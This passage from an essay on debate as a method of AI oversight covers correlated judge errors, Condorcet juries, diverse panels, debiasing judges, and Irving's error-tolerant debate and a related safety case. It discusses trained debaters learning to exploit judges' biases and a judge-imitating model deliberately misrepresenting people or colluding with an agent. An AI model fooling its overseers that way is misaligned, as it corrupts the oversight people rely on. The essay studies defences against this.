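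0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10,

or about a hundred times higher. No paper reported its results incorrectly. A person checking one paper at a time could approve all ten, because the problem lies in what they have in common.

Comparing the papers in pairs might not reveal the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if you toss two coins and place a third heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, any two of the three coins look unrelated, even though together they determine the remaining one.

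AI could make such connections more common and harder to find, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and can produce far more papers than people can read.

One reply is that people can ask about the connections directly, with questions such as "Do these papers rely on the same theory?" In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to raise such a question, and a judge who would never have thought of it may still be able to answer it. This reply seems right for connections that somebody can identify, such as two papers using the same technique. Asking does not help with an assumption so widespread that neither the researchers nor either copy of the model notices it.

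Another reply is that an assessment can be right even if some of its parts are wrong. Some recent forms of debate, including prover-estimator debate, favour arguments that still hold after a few mistakes. But an argument that holds when two or three of its ten papers are bad may not hold if all ten fail together.

Reviewers could also rely on fewer papers, which would leave fewer connections to miss. But if an AI agent picks the most important ones, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the whole body of research. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. People could then examine the few new studies closely. However, the studies would score higher if they agreed with the original research, so a mistake that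 runs through all of it would probably appear in them too.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a question helps whenever the parts are easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they think it is not yet known whether this is true of safety research. They propose testing it on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results but the model does not. Non-experts could try to judge the work in parts, with AI help, and the experimenters could check whether the non-experts reached the right conclusion.

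## Whether panels, training and stricter rules make up for bias

Splitting a question into parts still leaves biased people judging the parts. Developers could have several people judge each part, choose better judges and train them, or write rules under which some wrong verdicts do no harm.

### Majority votes

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, vote between two answers, and that each independently has the same probability p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

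Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. For three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which makes 65 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct majority verdicts for larger panels too.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
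|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 71 | 98 |
| 40 | 35 | 29 | 2 |

The theorem only makes sense if the question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this assumption as the theorem's central philosophical commitment.

The second row is the trouble for oversight. Recall the judge who averages 85 per cent, being right 90 per cent of the time on nine tenths of question types and 40 per cent on the rest. A panel of seven such judges, voting independently, would average

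0.9 × 0.997 + 0.1 × 0.290 ≈ 0.93.

Suppose each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on nine tenths of questions, but only 40 per cent of the time on the remaining tenth, where they share a bias. If seven such judges voted independently and the majority decided, an experimenter would see overall accuracy rise from 85 per cent for one judge to 93 per cent for the panel. But on the questions affected by the bias, accuracy would fall from 40 to 29 per cent. A debater that could steer disputes towards those questions would therefore get wrong answers accepted more often by the panel than by one judge.

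Voting also helps less in training than in a single important decision, because random errors cancel out over many training debates anyway, whether seven people judge one debate or one person judges each of seven. A majority of judges drawn at random from one pool favours the true answer only when more than half of the pool would get the question right, which is also when a single judge from that pool favours it. Voting therefore makes the true answer more likely to win only on questions where a single judge would already favour it.

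### Errors that jurors share

Jurors who make the same mistakes add little to each other. *SLMJury*, a test of small AI models as judges, includes a formula for this. Let e be the chance that one juror errs, K the number of jurors, and ρ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the jurors always err together. The variance of the share of wrong votes is then

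e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If K jurors each err at rate e and their errors are independent, the share of jurors who err has variance e(1 − e)/K. If each pair of jurors' errors has correlation ρ, the K jurors have the same variance as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, seven jurors are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and no number of jurors is equivalent to more than two. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best panel of three models judged 89.61 per cent of answers correctly, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

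Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling the same AI model several times, and tested them on 419 pairs of answers designed to trick a judge. For juries of Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, which makes five jurors equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 per cent of the time with one, three and five jurors. Because the model starts below 50 per cent, Condorcet's formula predicts that accuracy would fall to 44 and then 43 per cent if the jurors were independent. Correlated errors therefore prevented the decline the theorem predicts for weak jurors, but they also prevent the gains it predicts for better ones. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent either.

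In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), however, panels of three samples from one model were much better at identifying faulty steps in written reasoning than any of the three samples alone. The gain came mainly from finding more of the real faults. This would make sense if panel members search for faults rather than vote, since one can point out a fault that another missed. Even so, the best performance a panel could reach was higher with stronger models.

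These figures show how shared errors affect a jury, but they don't measure how similar people's errors are. People probably differ from each other more than samples from one model do. But belief bias and the tendency to accept plausible statements are so common that the members of an ordinary panel would share them.

### Juries with different blind spots

If shared errors are the problem, developers could choose jurors whose errors differ. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), that diverse juries may reduce judge hacking. They also predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias.

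A hypothetical example shows how a diverse jury could help. Suppose there are 1,000 types of question, and each person is reliably wrong about 100 of them. A debater facing one known judge has 100 types to exploit. If three jurors' blind spots are unrelated, at least two of them are wrong on only about 28 types. With seven jurors, a majority is wrong on about three. A trained debater would find it much harder to steer the dispute to one of those three types than to one of 100. But if 20 of the types fool nearly everybody, no jury of this kind gets the number below 20, and a debater would learn through training to exploit those types.

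The benefit here comes from diversity, and developers could get much of it by giving each debate to one judge from a varied pool. A jury has further advantages if its members do more than cast equal votes. AISI suggests giving less weight to a person's less confident verdicts, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This can overturn a majority. If four people out of ten are right and 90 per cent confident, while six are wrong and 55 per cent confident, weighting votes by confidence favours the four by 360 to 330. It could also backfire, because a debater might learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

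There is little evidence from debates. Of the arrangements of human judges that Carro and colleagues tried, weighting three people's votes by confidence was the most accurate. Panels of identical AI judges kept a false belief when most members shared it, and discussion among AI judges helped only in diverse panels. The researchers did not test voting in those panels or train debaters against any jury, so their work does not test the main prediction about judge hacking.

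### Looking for superjudges

Some people may be much better judges than others. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell take this idea from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professional forecasters. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, even with limited time and information, and seemed less prone to cognitive bias. They succeeded partly because of the methods they used, and they did better with practice and in teams. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

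Staying accurate for years is important evidence of a judge's skill, because people can score well on a short test by luck. If 100 equally able people each judged 20 debates, with an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, about seven of them would get at least 19 right. A developer who hired those seven would find that they still got only about 80 per cent of later debates right on average.

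A longer test needs many questions with known answers, and the forecasting project found it hard to assemble a good supply of them. Irving and Askell would ideally like to select judges without an answer key. One could compare people's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think, but any such filter can introduce bias. Selecting people who agree with the majority removes careless judges, but it also removes anyone who notices what the others miss. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* selected judges partly by their agreement with other judges, which is reasonable for reading-comprehension questions but would make a jury less diverse.

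The skill judges gain from training would also have to carry over to subjects where nobody can test it. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between subjects, but they think the ability to assess arguments might, since it is different from knowledge. The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Trial judges, who assess arguments for a living, still rely on misleading intuitions, and people who knew detective stories well did worse than others at judging debates about them.

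Experiments with AI judges give some support to selecting capable judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was capable enough, much as Irving and Askell had guessed for people. But this threshold separates stronger models from weaker ones, and it may have no close equivalent among human judges.

A superjudge who does well against today's debaters might do worse once debaters train on that judge's verdicts. One answer is to keep training the judge too. A 2026 experiment with images, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, tested this with AI judges. When the judge did not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. When the judge kept learning from the current advisers, consultancy did about as well as debate. Such feedback may therefore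 improve a judge's accuracy as much as adding an opposing debater does, but people can get it only on questions whose answers somebody knows.

### Training people against bias

Forecasting also provides some of the best evidence that training works. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. Irving and Askell cite evidence that the benefit lasted one to two years.

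A debate judge who is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence has a Brier score of 0.16. A 10 per cent improvement would lower it to 0.144, the score of an equally well-calibrated judge who is right about 83 per cent of the time. That is a good result for an hour's work, but the gain is smaller than the difference between debate and consultancy in the successful reading experiments.

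Training aimed at particular biases has produced larger effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues found that playing an educational computer game once reduced people's measured biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, by at least 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent two months later. Watching a video reduced them by at least 19 per cent at both times.

People might do well on such tests only because they know what the tests are about. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore gave 290 graduate students a business case without telling them that it measured bias. Students who had received the training beforehand were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. This is evidence that the skill can transfer from a training exercise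 to a different kind of problem, although the students faced no opponent trying to exploit them.

Whether a reduction of that size would be enough depends on how often the judge is fooled to begin with. If a false argument of some type wins 60 per cent of the time, a 29 per cent reduction brings that to 43 per cent, and training an AI system on the judge's verdicts would begin to favour the truth. If the argument wins 75 per cent of the time, the same reduction leaves it at 53 per cent, and the system would still be rewarded for using it. Training judges against known biases also leaves unknown ones in place, and the system can learn to exploit a bias that nobody has identified.

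### Checklists and instructions

Many wrong verdicts come from lapses that a checklist might prevent. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates their judges got wrong and found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 per cent. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition, and in 17 per cent the judge had misunderstood the question. Some debates had more than one of these problems. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which reports the 2024 experiment with AI debaters, attributes 25 per cent of wrong debate verdicts to inattention and 5 per cent to misleading intuitions.

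A checklist could ask the judge to restate the question, list each side's main evidence, and note which objections remain unanswered. Michael and colleagues' judges decided 84 per cent of debates correctly. A checklist that corrected every error involving inattention would have raised that to about 90 per cent, but a real one would achieve less.

Restating the question may be useful. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts on a problem in theoretical computer science, in which the lay judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so did not correct a simple mistake. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem, but a single debate is only anecdotal evidence.

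The tests closest to a checklist have had disappointing results. In Recchia and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote questions to help participants check its answers. These made no overall difference, although many were poor and there was no opposing debater. In the study of mock jurors and hair comparison, the judge's instructions had no effect, but an opposing expert did.

It is more plausible that telling judges to concentrate on evidence would help. In the detective-story debates, people who relied on physical evidence were right more often, but they had chosen to focus on it themselves, so a proper test would randomly assign the instruction. Instructions clearly can matter in a debate with an AI judge. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, one of the gains they measured fell by about half.

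Checklists also take time. According to AISI, the best policy is to decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, and it is an open question whether people judging AI outputs do this. A judge who spends an hour on a debate that nobody could settle could have used that time to judge several others well.

Some rules restrict the debaters instead. Irving and Askell ask whether people would judge better if debaters had to use calm, factual statements, though they admit that emotional debates might be easier to judge. They also suggest phrasing probability questions as frequencies, such as 3 people in 100, because this may reduce known biases. Limiting debaters' word count did help in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, but the judge was an AI.

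### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

All these measures try to reduce people's errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead designs a debate that gives safe answers in spite of them. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to defeat it:

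1. Alice supports her claim with an argument that depends on a person's answers to many small questions.
2. Bob chooses a rule, R, that marks some questions for rejection.
3. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, so that Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x comes from an agreed distribution, μ.
4. Whenever the argument needs the person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.
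5. Alice wins only if her claim still follows.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 100 studies are sound. The judge approves 57, but eight of those approvals are mistakes, so only 49 studies are sound and the claim is false. If ε is 10 per cent, Bob can overrule up to ten of the judge's answers, including the eight mistakes, and win. In general, whenever people make no more errors than Bob is allowed to overrule, he can correct them all and defeat any false claim if he plays optimally.

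Bob can also overrule correct answers. If 70 studies are sound and the judge approves exactly those, Bob can reduce the number approved only to 60, and Alice still wins. But if 55 are sound, he can reduce it to 45, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on a fraction ε of questions.

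Like prover-estimator debate, the method does not cover fragile arguments. Engineers often make a fragile computation reliable by adding redundancy, as error-correcting codes do. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether similar theorems hold for arguments in ordinary language. If they do, Alice might be able to rebuild some fragile arguments to withstand Bob's changes.

Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question in advance, so Irving tries to make the rule practical by adapting cross-examination, in which an earlier copy of a debater is questioned. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. During the debate they ask Cliff whether to reject each question, and reset him every time so that his answers can't depend on what has happened since. They also test him on a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would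 have to work out a good strategy for the whole debate before it begins.

### Which questions the errors are measured over

The fraction ε means little without a specified distribution of questions, μ. Irving considers both a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which may be concentrated on people's weak points. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to make debate safe.

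Measuring Bob's allowance over ordinary questions is a problem for Alice too. If he may overrule one per cent of the answers to a million questions, he can overrule 10,000, and a single debate might depend on only 100. Bob could overrule all 100 and stay well within his limit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this objection with an analogy that replaces the person with an oracle, which gives the correct answer to whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If Alice can't prove the answer for some program herself, she needs the oracle, but the answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can change every relevant one.

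Measuring on the questions that arise in debates partly avoids this, and developers can find out what those questions are by watching the trained debaters. They still have to assume that people answer all but a fraction ε of them correctly. Wei Dai also objected that no experiment can verify this assumption, because many of the questions have no independent answer to compare people's answers with.

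Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and developers can compare an ordinary judge's answers with the team's. This gives some idea of ε if they know μ, which he accepts is hard. To be 95 per cent confident that a judge errs on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, developers would need about 300 answers in a row without an error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They would still miss any error that the team shared with the judge.

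Otherwise, developers can set ε, the allowance for human error, by trial. They would raise it until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing". The method finds the largest allowance that still leaves a useful system, but false claims can win if people's true error rate is higher.

Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number, ε, was too simple to describe judges' errors. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and those mistakes may be mostly random, but someone manipulating them causes errors in a predictable direction. A developer who measured ε with rested volunteers and harmless debaters could badly underestimate it.

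### What a safety case would need from its judges

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows how a developer might use such an estimate. For an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, the developer would try to establish that the agent's own error rate is at most ε. The developer would then treat the remaining errors as if a hostile and very competent system had chosen them. If the agent took 10,000 actions and ε were 1 per cent, the developer would have to show that 100 coordinated bad actions could not cause an unacceptable outcome.

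The agent can only be as accurate as the verdicts used to train it. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out, so they require limits only on systematic ones. They limit how far people's judgements can depart from reality, and how far the model that imitates those people in most training debates can depart from their judgements. If people are systematically wrong on 3 per cent of questions and the model misrepresents them on another 2 per cent, the training signal could be wrong on 5 per cent.

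Evidence about the human judges would come from trial debates. In mathematics and similar subjects, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, researchers can check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, but these checks could miss biases that nobody has thought of. The main worry about the model is that it might deliberately misrepresent the human judges, perhaps in collusion with the agent. A developer might respond with tests showing that the model cannot deceive in this way, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable model.

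Good judges would not be enough if the structure of the debate hid mistakes from them. A debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, as in the iceberg debate. A judge who sees only the last small question could answer it correctly without noticing the change in meaning. Cross-examination addresses this, but prover-estimator debate, which the safety case uses as its example, does not.

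Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they do not say how low the systematic error rate has to be. They are tentatively optimistic that better tools and the right number and type of judges will lower that rate. They also suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong, which would avoid judges' known weaknesses if the honest side could still argue its position without those claims.
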